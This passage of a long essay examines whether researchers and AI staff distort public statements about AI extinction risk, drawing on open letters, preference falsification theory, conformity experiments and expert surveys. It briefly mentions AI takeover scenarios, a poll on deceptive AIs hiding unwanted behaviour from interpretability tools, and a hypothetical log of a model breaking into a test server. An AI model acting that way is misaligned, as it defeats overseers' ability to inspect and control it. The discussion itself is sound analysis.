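Whatever the balance of shame, listeners can't excuse every false alarm. A post on Grace's blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, points out that when someone correctly calls a danger unlikely, it usually won't happen, but accepting this as an excuse would let an alarmist be wrong any number of times without consequence. The post proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them. Someone who gave twenty separate dangers a 5% chance each should see about one of them happen. Scoring could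 work for predictions about product recalls or outbreaks, but not for human extinction.

### Is plain speaking punished?

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and co-author, thinks people who worry about AI overestimate how much they would lose by saying so. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) argues that if speakers seem ashamed of thinking that AI might kill everyone, listeners will treat the idea as shameful, and that listeners are more likely to pay attention if speakers present it as an obvious and serious problem. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to be frank, but they went no further than suggesting that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping humanity out, perhaps starting within three years.

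Soares's best evidence comes from requests for endorsements of his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a striking result for a book with such a blunt message, but the sample is small and they chose whom to ask.

Soares also reports the less encouraging replies. Cold emails to famous people got few answers, and most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. Some officials praised the book privately, but when he wrote, none of the members of Congress among them would endorse it publicly. Soares takes the private praise as a sign that people are ready for the message. It also suggests that politicians still think being associated with it could hurt them. Those who say nothing in public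 will look unconcerned to voters and other politicians.

Soares's evidence is also limited to how listeners react, and a speaker risks more than that. A senator may admire a policy adviser's frankness while the adviser's employer thinks it has lost the organisation access to other offices. Soares faces little of that risk because he works at an institute that exists to deliver this warning. He and a friend who had helped draft SB-1047, the California bill mentioned earlier, disagreed over whether franker language would have helped. The friend thought the bill had failed because it was slightly too controversial, while Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation because it asked for so little. Soares accepts that the bill's failure fits both views. The endorsements surprised the friend, who still wasn't sure that a bolder approach would have worked in 2023.

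Another objection came from a reader who agreed that people should state their concerns plainly but thought it a mistake to treat them as obvious. Listeners who don't find the concerns obvious may feel that the speaker takes them for idiots. If so, some of the penalty for voicing alarm comes from how people express it, and they could avoid that part without hiding what they believe.

### What employers have done

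Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75. He said publicly that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. He described an ordinary reluctance to embarrass the people he worked with, not an employer that had silenced him. Whistleblower laws can't remove that reluctance. A scientist near the end of a celebrated career can escape it by retiring, which a 30-year-old engineer usually can't do.

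In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI's exit papers barred departing employees from ever disparaging the company, and that those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the shares he could lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After the terms became public, Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company removed the provision and released most former employees from the promise not to disparage it.

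Former employees who had signed the promise not to criticize OpenAI could still criticize AI in general. They could say on a podcast that AI had an even chance of killing everyone, but not that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests. The terms therefore discouraged the specific claims that insiders are best placed to make, while leaving them free to make sweeping predictions that nobody could check.

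In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it mostly covers illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the letter as part of a pattern also seen at Meta, Google and Twitter. Companies hire idealists to build safeguards and gradually lose interest, some of the idealists speak out, and management then dissolves the team and announces that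 its work is now everyone's responsibility.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing staff responsible for handling critical safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These rules make it safer to report that a particular model has dangerous abilities and that managers are ignoring them. They give little protection to an engineer who tells a newspaper that she puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20%, and they can't stop colleagues from avoiding her afterwards.

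By July 2026 speaking out looked much less risky, at least in general terms. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The organisers published names, job titles and employers, but let people sign anonymously. akrolsmir (2026), who saved a copy of the list on the day it appeared, counted 867 named and 267 anonymous signers. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote under his own name that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Two years earlier, the OpenAI employees who asked for a right to warn while still working there had withheld their names.

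This time the employers supported the letter. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). An OpenAI employee who signed was publicly agreeing with her chief executive, which few people are afraid to do. Still, nearly a quarter of signers withheld their names. They may have feared a manager, a future employer or strangers online, or just wanted privacy.

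*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a tally in which 9.8% of staff at Anthropic signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. Perhaps it was easiest to sign at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, or perhaps worried people choose to work there. We can't assume that the 90% or more at each company who didn't sign are unconcerned, since they include sales and office staff and people who may never have seen the letter.

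The risks of voicing alarm may have softened the letter's wording. The signers didn't ask any company to slow down now, and they wrote of capabilities outrunning "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" without mentioning extinction. In thezvi's view this was a good trade, because a much stronger letter couldn't have kept so many important signatures. Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling". Both seem to agree that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signers, though some would have stayed away because they disagreed with it rather than out of fear.

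Letters that employers had not endorsed give a useful comparison. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the signers, all unnamed, warned in late 2025 that their company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth". In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to resist Pentagon demands over the military use of AI. Signers could again stay anonymous, according to *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (Axios, 2026). The letters differ in subject and company, so the contrast isn't a clean test, but it is what we would expect if employees fear opposing their employer more than they fear sounding alarmed about AI.

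### Where alarm pays and where it costs

The incentive depends on who is listening and whom the warning criticises. The table shows its likely direction in each setting, but not its size.

| Setting | Likely direction | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at a safety nonprofit, speaking to colleagues or donors | Alarm pays | Jobs and grants depend on the concern, and doubt is the awkward view |
| An AI company's leader, speaking about AI in general | Alarm often pays | It can help with recruits and regulators, though it may invite rules that hurt the business |
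| An employee signing a letter that the employer endorses | Little cost | Managers have already agreed |
| An employee criticising the employer's own conduct | Alarm costs | The job, future references and sometimes shares are at stake |
| A researcher among colleagues who find the danger far-fetched | Alarm costs | The researcher may lose standing |
| An elected official speaking publicly | Alarm probably costs | Some praise in private what they won't endorse in public |

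The evidence is strongest for employees who criticise their own company, because OpenAI's terms were written down and Kokotajlo was prepared to give up his shares rather than accept them. For academic researchers, it is mostly personal accounts and imagined scenarios, and some of it is old. AI risk seemed "flakey" as a subject in 2012, but the heads of the largest AI companies now talk about it, so a young researcher today probably has less to lose by raising it than Price's colleagues did.

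One person can also face both incentives. A safety researcher at an AI company may win applause at a workshop for saying that AI could end civilisation, but hesitate to say publicly that her company's next model needs another month of testing. Outsiders would learn more from the complaint about the model, but the general warning is less risky for her to make.

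## What does research on conformity and preference falsification show?

People who adjust what they say to suit an audience mislead one another as well as outsiders. Kuran based his theory of preference falsification on this idea in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. He wanted to explain how governments and policies that most people dislike can look popular for decades and then fall within weeks, as several communist governments in Eastern Europe did in 1989.

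### Private opinion and public opinion

In Kuran's theory, a speaker weighs three payoffs. The intrinsic payoff is what she gains if her statement changes the outcome, for example by helping to pass a law she wants. One speaker among thousands rarely changes the outcome, so this payoff is usually close to zero. The reputational payoff is the reward or punishment she gets from the people who hear her. The expressive payoff is the satisfaction of saying what she thinks, which shrinks the further her statement is from her belief.

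Suppose Mei puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2% and works at an institute where everyone else says 30%. If she says 2%, she loses 5 points of standing. If she says 30%, she keeps her standing but loses 7 points of self-respect. Saying 10% would lose her 2 points of each, so she says 10%. The next doubter to join will find one more colleague on the worried side and feel slightly more pressure than Mei did. In Kuran's theory, speakers reward and punish one another, so the pressure to express a view grows as more people express it.

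Kuran uses "private opinion" for the views people hold and "public opinion" for the views they profess. A clear majority can privately favour a reform that an equally clear majority publicly opposes. He also distinguishes falsification from self-censorship, which is keeping quiet. Most people who are afraid to sound alarmed about AI probably keep quiet. A careful listener may notice their silence, but Mei's 10% looks like any other estimate.

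Kuran argues that a second generation may sincerely support what the first only pretended to support. For example, to make her stated 10% convincing, Mei has to give reasons for it and keep her reasons for 2% to herself. New recruits then learn the subject partly from insincere arguments, and never hear the objections that the people making them privately hold. An anonymous ballot wouldn't reveal this, because the recruits would be reporting their real beliefs.

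Kuran thought this most likely where people learn about a subject from others rather than from experience, and where no dissenters publicly present alternatives. AI risk meets the first condition because nobody has experienced human extinction. It hardly meets the second, because critics such as Ng and LeCun regularly publish their objections. A recruit to a safety institute can easily read them, although her colleagues may not encourage her to take them seriously.

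### How one person's caution can silence nine

If pressure depends on how many people have already spoken, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before that person will. Suppose ten researchers at an AI company all privately think its next model is dangerous. The first will say so even if no one else has, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first researcher speaks, then the second, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

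If the second researcher were slightly more cautious and waited for two others instead of one, the first would speak and nobody would follow, because everyone else needs to hear at least two people. All ten would be as worried as before, and only one threshold would have changed. But a journalist would report a staff revolt before the change and a lone eccentric after it. The same thresholds would produce the same results among ten people at a safety nonprofit who all privately think that the danger is exaggerated.

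A small push can restart the process. If a famous scientist outside the company says the model is dangerous, and the researchers count her, two people have now spoken. That is enough for the second and third researchers to speak, which makes four, and soon everyone has spoken. The simulated warners in the "Crying wolf" studies behaved similarly. Kuran thinks this is why revolutions surprise even the people who take part in them. Nobody can see the thresholds in advance, and people often don't know how many others share their view.

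People's later recollections are also weak evidence of what they believed at the time. Kuran points out that once a revolution succeeds, people who were content with the old order have a reason to say they had always opposed it. Similarly, a scientist who says in 2026 that she has been worried about AI for ten years may have kept quiet until others spoke up, or she may have changed her mind last year and want to seem far-sighted.

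The theory's main weakness as a guide to any particular field is that a calm consensus looks the same whether everyone honestly agrees or most people are pretending. Kuran accepts that the theory cannot predict when a consensus will break, and has said that a theory that correctly predicted the timing of revolutions would refute him. Finding out whether a consensus is sincere requires comparing what its members say in public with what they say in private.

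### An honest adviser who shades the truth

In Kuran's account, people misstate their views to be liked, or at least left alone. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that an adviser can mislead people even if she cares only about good decisions. In his example, a social scientist who is not racist concludes that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she tells a policy maker so, he will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other subjects. She has useful advice on those subjects and wants him to listen to it, so she recommends affirmative action. But if advisers do this, the policy maker can't learn much even from a sincere recommendation.

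Morris's model also applies to a minister who asks an adviser whether a new AI model is dangerous. Suppose the minister initially puts the chance of danger at 50%, and the adviser's tests are right 90% of the time. He thinks there is an 80% chance that she is honest and a 20% chance that she is an alarmist who says "dangerous" whatever the tests show. If honest advisers report their tests truthfully, he should put the chance of danger at 77% when she says "dangerous", compared with 90% if he were sure she was honest. If she says "safe", he should put it at 10%.

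The minister also learns about the adviser. If the adviser says "safe", she must be honest, because an alarmist would never say it. If she says "dangerous" and the AI system turns out to be safe, the chance that she is honest falls from 80% to 29%. In this theoretical model, she loses some reputation even if the system does turn out to be dangerous. The chance then falls to 78%, because an alarmist would have given that warning every time and an honest adviser only when her tests pointed that way.

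An honest adviser who will have to advise the minister on other models next year wants to be believed then. A warning now could make her look like an alarmist, so she has a reason to call this model safe even if the tests show it is dangerous. If many honest advisers do this, warnings come mostly from alarmists, so a warning damages an adviser's reputation even more and the next honest adviser is more tempted to stay silent about the danger. Morris proves that if advisers care enough about their future influence, the minister learns nothing from what they say.

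Now suppose the minister suspects the adviser of working for the industry and saying "safe" whatever the tests show. An honest adviser can then protect her reputation by exaggerating the danger. Accusations of bias can therefore change what honest experts say, pushing them away from whichever bias the listener suspects. Sacks's talk of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" gives a worried scientist a reason to sound relaxed when she briefs his allies, while a colleague who briefs activists suspicious of Big Tech has a reason to sound grim.

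Listeners may still have reason to consider an adviser's reputation. In Morris's model, concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps the listener work out whom to trust, and these benefits can outweigh the loss of honest advice. The model also assumes that advisers face no direct penalty for what they say and that the listener cannot check their information. An adviser who can show a minister a log of an AI model breaking into a test server doesn't have to rely on her reputation. One who says that the chance of extinction is 15% has little else to rely on, so concern for reputation should distort P(doom) estimates more than claims about what a particular AI model can do.

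### Calling out the wrong answer

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would go along with a group that was obviously wrong. He put one real subject among six to eight actors and asked everyone to say which of three lines matched a fourth. When the actors all gave the same wrong answer, the subjects gave it too 36.8% of the time. When subjects wrote their answers down instead of saying them aloud, errors fell sharply. Evidently, many of those who conformed aloud had seen the right answer but didn't want to say it.

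Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern. Each sat with five actors and judged ten sets of lines, and the actors gave wrong answers to six of them. On those six, the subjects were wrong 33% of the time, which is close to Asch's result but above the 25% average in a review of 44 earlier replications. Almost nobody made a mistake when the actors answered correctly.

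Half of the subjects in Bern received a Swiss franc for each correct answer, and their error rate was 25%. A franc is not much, so a larger payment might have reduced it further. But payment does not always make people more independent. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment in which 90 participants had to identify people they had seen. A chance of winning $20 for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. Someone who isn't sure of the answer and wants to get it right has good reason to copy other people. The probability of an AI catastrophe is very hard to estimate, so rewarding experts for accuracy might make them agree more.

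Franzen and Mader also asked the subjects five political questions after the actors had answered. When the actors said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72% of the subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the actors said they should not. The average difference across the five questions was 38 percentage points. The subjects were students who didn't know the others in the room, and the questions were mild ones that they may rarely have thought about. A researcher who has spent ten years on AI risk should be harder to sway, but she may also have more reason to conform, because she has to keep working with her colleagues.

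Nobody in Bern answered the political questions in private, so the 38 points could come partly from people who hid their opinions and partly from people who formed one while listening to the others. Other experiments suggest that both happen. In a small study from 1955, 19% of people answering alone agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of those who saw a group agree, although their own answers were anonymous. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change* (Mallinson and Hatemi, 2018), 38% of people changed their opinion on a local political issue after discussing it face to face for 30 to 45 minutes, compared with 8% of those who only read information contradicting their view. That study had 58 participants, so its percentages are rough.

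### What listeners lose

*Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri 2021) shows that listeners can't correct for exaggeration by subtracting a fixed amount when some people care more than others about how they look. If every researcher at an institute adds ten percentage points to her private estimate of the risk, an outsider who knows this can subtract ten and recover the estimates. But suppose one researcher says 20% because she believes it, and another says 20% but believes 5%. No single correction works for both, and the outsider can't tell from their answers which one is exaggerating.

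Braghieri asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to rate from 0 to 10 how far they agreed with ten sensitive statements, on subjects such as reparations for slavery and trigger warnings. He promised half of them anonymity and hinted to the other half that about 200 fellow students might see their names and answers. The second group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view that students considered more acceptable on campus. Moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals did, so the gap between them and liberals was one and a half times as large in private as in public.

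Braghieri measured how much information the public answers had lost by testing how well each group's answers predicted other facts about the students, including their politics, whether they supported an anonymous petition, and how much of a $100 prize they would give to a women's organisation. Public answers carried 25 to 50% less information than private ones. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure* that the published version of the study, which added a second California campus, put the loss at 30 to 50%. The average shift was modest, but the loss of information was large because the shift was so uneven.

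Other students did not make the right corrections. In the 2021 version, those who tried to predict the private answers estimated the average shift fairly well, but most did not realise that it depended mainly on political leaning. In the published version, students tended to take their peers' public statements at face value unless the researchers drew attention to the pressure. Evidently, members of a community who know its pressures well can still misread one another.

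Public statements can predict how people act when they think nobody else is watching, even when the statements are easy to make. Angeli and Lowe (2025), in *Virtue Signals*, tested whether American academics who tweeted in support of racial justice treated Black and White students differently from those who didn't. They sent each of 11,450 academics an email from an invented student asking for a meeting, with a name that sounded either Black or White. Academics who had never tweeted about racial justice were 5.3 percentage points less likely to agree to meet a Black student than a White one, while those who had tweeted about it were 1.9 points more likely to.

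But the tweets predicted almost nothing if academics wrote them just after George Floyd's murder in May 2020, when many people were tweeting about racial justice and the pressure to speak was high. Tweets from several months later were informative again. If AI is similar, a researcher's remark in a quiet year is better evidence of her beliefs than her signature on a letter that half her office is signing. About half of the graduate students Angeli and Lowe surveyed made the opposite mistake to Braghieri's students and thought the tweets were close to meaningless. Someone who dismisses every warning about AI as a performance may be making the same mistake.

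Job security doesn't seem to stop people from censoring themselves. In 2021 the psychologist Cory Clark and her co-authors surveyed 470 psychology professors at American universities about ten conclusions that many in the field consider taboo. Professors who were more confident that a taboo conclusion was true said they censored themselves more, which would make the field look more united against those conclusions than it is. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship as untenured ones. The professors were describing their own behavior, and some may have exaggerated how much they held back. But their answers suggest that permanent posts would not be enough to make AI safety researchers speak freely.

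### Wrong about the neighbours

People can also feel pressure from a majority that does not exist. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied young married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives could work. The vast majority privately supported women working outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many similar men did. They were wrong even about men from their own neighbourhoods, despite a financial incentive to guess accurately.

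The researchers then told a random selection of the men what the others really thought. Those men became more willing to help their wives look for work, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home. Since the researchers had changed nothing else, this is strong evidence that the mistaken belief had been holding some of the men back. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that people underestimated support for women working, but found markedly different patterns on the question of how a mother's job affects her family. People can misjudge their neighbours on one question and not on a closely related one, so the Saudi findings alone don't show that AI researchers misjudge each other.

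### Is AI safety like this?

Nobody appears to have run an experiment like Braghieri's on AI safety researchers, asking the same questions in public and in private, so preference falsification in the field has not been directly measured in either direction. Three other sources provide indirect evidence.

The most useful evidence is a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) asked them whether they agreed with various statements, and then whether they thought the research community agreed. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, within five years, but they thought the community did. They also thought their colleagues saw safety research and progress in AI capabilities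 as incompatible, though most did not.

This misjudgement looks like pluralistic ignorance, and it could make a researcher with longer timelines keep quiet, but it doesn't show that anyone did. It could also arise when everyone is honest, if the people who expect powerful AI soonest write the most about it and readers therefore overestimate how common that view is. The researchers were very good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues favoured, so they were not wrong about each other in general. Nearly all of them were recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong, and the questions they misjudged were about timelines and research strategy, not about how likely a catastrophe is.

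The 17 interviews in *Big Picture AI Safety*, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, came closer to addressing that question. Seven of the experts broadly accepted the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and was more worried that AI would lock in extreme inequality. Alex Turner thought that many assumptions behind the takeover story no longer held, because language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people want.

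The interviews probably overstate how divided the field is, since the interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion. But everyone he approached took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. The field may also look united to outsiders even if nobody is hiding disagreement. The interviewer noted that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations, so outsiders mostly see the views that someone has written up.

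Turner and Belrose let the interviewer publish their objections under their names. People who feared serious punishment for dissent would be unlikely to do that, although established researchers can speak frankly at less risk than someone applying for a first grant. The experts also disagreed about which way the field's public statements were distorted. Four thought that some people in the field pushed views that were too extreme or weird, while David Krueger thought people were too afraid to say things like "AI might take over".

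Four of the experts complained about deference, which seems to have bothered them more than dishonesty did. Ole Jorgensen thought many people defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring", and Turner worried about hero worship of a few leading thinkers. If these four are right, many researchers are like Ravi, the chip designer who borrowed his estimate. An experiment like Braghieri's might then find almost no falsification among them.

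The third source is a set of 2026 polls by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings. Fourteen researchers first answered privately on an 11-point scale from disagreement to agreement. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) then put the same statements to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, who cast 1,444 votes across 15 polls. Among the forum voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect their inner workings, while the researchers were almost evenly split.

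The two groups also disagreed about s-risks, the risks of suffering on an enormous scale. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 on whether extra work on s-risks was more important than extra work on existential risk, and the community averaged −1.2. This comparison can't isolate the effect of privacy, because the groups were made up of different people, chosen in different ways. A commenter counted about five of the fourteen panel members who worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and two more who focused on suffering, so the panel would probably have favoured s-risk work in public too. As CaML acknowledges, people also read the statements differently. One reader said that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions.

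### How to tell falsification from agreement

The cleanest test would be to ask AI safety researchers for their estimates of the risk, and tell a random half of them that their colleagues will see their names and answers. If the researchers honestly agree, the two halves should give similar estimates. The named half should give higher estimates at safety nonprofits if people there are hiding doubts, and lower estimates at AI companies if people there are hiding worries. These shifts could cancel out in a combined average, so the experiment would have to report the two workplaces separately.

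A second test would ask researchers to guess their colleagues' anonymous answers, and then show some of them the true results. Someone who had been pretending should change what she says in public but not her private estimate. Someone who had sincerely deferred to a majority that turned out not to exist should change both. The economist Stefano Fiorin did something similar with American views on immigration. He offered people a bonus if they let researchers donate to an anti-immigration organisation on their behalf. Fewer people accepted when they expected the surveyor to see their choice, but the difference disappeared when they thought Donald Trump was more popular. They had apparently been hiding a view they already held.

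People who change jobs offer a less controlled test. If a researcher leaves a safety nonprofit for a biology department and her stated estimate of the risk falls from 20% to 3% within a month, she was probably overstating it before. A slow decline over several years would fit motivated belief better. But she may now be understating the risk to impress the biologists, or she may have left because she had stopped believing in the work. Asking her anonymously before and after the move would help separate these explanations.

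A sudden change of opinion across the whole field is weaker evidence of preference falsification than Kuran's theory might suggest. A cascade can make hundreds of people voice concern within weeks, but so can a startling new model, because honest people who see the same evidence may change their minds together. A sudden change in public statements would be stronger evidence if anonymous estimates stayed flat. To detect this, someone would have to be collecting anonymous estimates regularly before the change began.

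The small size of the AI safety field makes preference falsification hard to measure there. By a standard calculation, an experiment needs about 270 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one Braghieri found. That total of about 540 is half of everyone who worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. An experiment with the roughly 125 people who answered Berg and colleagues could reliably detect only shifts at least about twice as large. A promise of anonymity also may not reassure people in such a small field, because a job title, an employer and a few years of experience can be enough to identify someone. List experiments and other methods that hide individual answers even from the researcher were designed for that problem, but most need even larger samples.

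## How far can surveys of AI experts be trusted?

An engineer who would never sign an open letter may still answer a survey, because the organisers won't publish her answer under her name. Surveys are therefore the closest thing to a record of what AI experts think in private.

The longest-running series of these surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, whose essay on fear and shame came up earlier. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest results, from a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues, and its title sums up their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Most of the argument has been about the larger 2023 survey, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The median respondent to that survey gave a 5% probability that AI will cause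 human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

Two other surveys produced very different figures. In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

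| | AI Impacts, 2023 | O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Summit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received it | Authors at six leading AI venues | Authors of AI papers on a preprint server | Leaders in existential risk and AI safety |
| Question | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar | The one thing that worries you most about AI | Probability of extinction or disempowerment by 2100, from any cause |
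| Answers | 2,778, or 15% of those contacted | 4,260 analysed, or 4.3% of those invited | 59 who agreed to share them |
| Names published | No | No | No |
| What an alarming answer could earn | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Perhaps some standing, if colleagues learned of it |
| Result | Median 5% | 3.4% named existential risk | Median 25%, mean 34% |

### A main worry is not a probability

The London figure is the share of researchers whose main worry is existential risk, while the 5% from AI Impacts is the median probability that researchers gave to extinction, so the first doesn't rebut the second. Suppose a hundred researchers each put the risk of extinction at 5% but worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening. AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, and the London figure would be zero. If instead three of the hundred were certain that AI will kill everyone and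 the other 97 were certain it won't, the AI Impacts median would be zero and the London figure would be 3%.

O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% figure for existential risk as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on speculative long-term risks. Few of the researchers they surveyed put extinction first, but no other worry dominated either. The most common, malicious use, came up in 10.6% of answers, and existential risk was not far behind bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%).

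The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk, but had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). An answer saying that humans would eventually lose their power to increasingly capable AI went under disempowerment, although AI Impacts' question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The five categories add up to 12%. That is an upper limit, because an answer could fall into up to three categories and some of these answers had little to do with catastrophe.

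Both groups of researchers were mostly hopeful. In the London survey 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and in the AI Impacts survey 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of those optimists also gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A researcher can, without contradiction, expect AI to do a lot of good, worry day to day about deepfakes, and put the chance of disaster at one in twenty.

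Questions about policy measure which policies researchers support, not how much risk they see. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could favour that because they see a 5% risk of extinction, or because they want society to have time to adjust to lost jobs.

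O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking for probabilities at all. They say it treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. AI Impacts' data give this objection some support. AI Impacts put three versions of the extinction question to different random groups. One asked about extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advances, and its median was 5%. Another asked only about cases where humans could not control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The cases in the second question are a subset of those in the first, so they can't be more probable.

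Forecasts of timing were even less consistent. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates differ. The 5% therefore shouldn't be treated as precise enough to distinguish from 8%. Grace makes the more modest claim that the survey showed some people who work in AI are worried about extinction, contrary to what people used to say. If nobody in the field had been worried, that would have been a good reason for the public to relax.

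### Who didn't answer?

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. Scientific American interviewed two of them for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. The question behind the 5% figure didn't ask for that assumption. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers. She guessed that the survey would attract junior people, who get less email, and people keen to have their voices heard.

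A third researcher, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. When AI Impacts announced the results on a forum, a commenter doubted that a 15% response rate could represent the field, since researchers who weren't concerned might never have opened the survey.

A survey will overstate concern about AI risk if concerned researchers are more likely to answer it. Suppose 1,000 researchers are invited and 250 of them are concerned about an AI catastrophe. If 20% of the concerned answer but only 10% of the others do, the organisers get 50 concerned replies and 75 unconcerned ones. The survey then finds that 40% of researchers are concerned, when the true share is 25%. The correction is to divide the odds among respondents by how many times likelier the concerned are to answer. Here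 they are twice as likely, so odds of 40 to 60 become 20 to 60, which is a share of 25%. If concerned researchers were instead half as likely to answer as everyone else, perhaps because they feared their employers, the survey would understate concern. The same 40% result would then give odds of 80 to 60, a true share of 57%.

The same correction shows how biased the AI Impacts sample would have to be to explain away its result. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. If these people were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be between 23% and 34%. The median estimate would probably fall below 5%, but a large minority of the profession would still be seriously worried. For the true share to be only 10%, worried researchers would have to be at least five and a half times as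 likely to answer as the rest. With an overall response rate of 15%, that would require 57% of worried researchers to answer, compared with about 10% of the rest.

Grace argues in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that nothing like this happened. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". The organisers wrote individually to every author they could find from the six venues, sent many reminders and paid participants about $50. Extinction didn't come up until the third page of questions, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Around 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering, as Dietterich did. If 15% of those contacted answered, the people who left were under 3% of everyone contacted, and about 82% never saw a question. Most of that 82% can't have been put off by the questions, though some may have recognised Grace's name or remembered an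 earlier edition.

Grace has some evidence that recognition had little effect. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI, and response rates barely varied. As she admits, this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. In 2024 she asked people who declined the survey to say why. Twelve did, and two of them gave as one reason that they didn't want to contribute to the consequences they expected from such research, such as calls to slow AI down. If a sixth of all non-respondents stayed away for that reason, the bias would be noticeable, but twelve people are far too few to show that they did.

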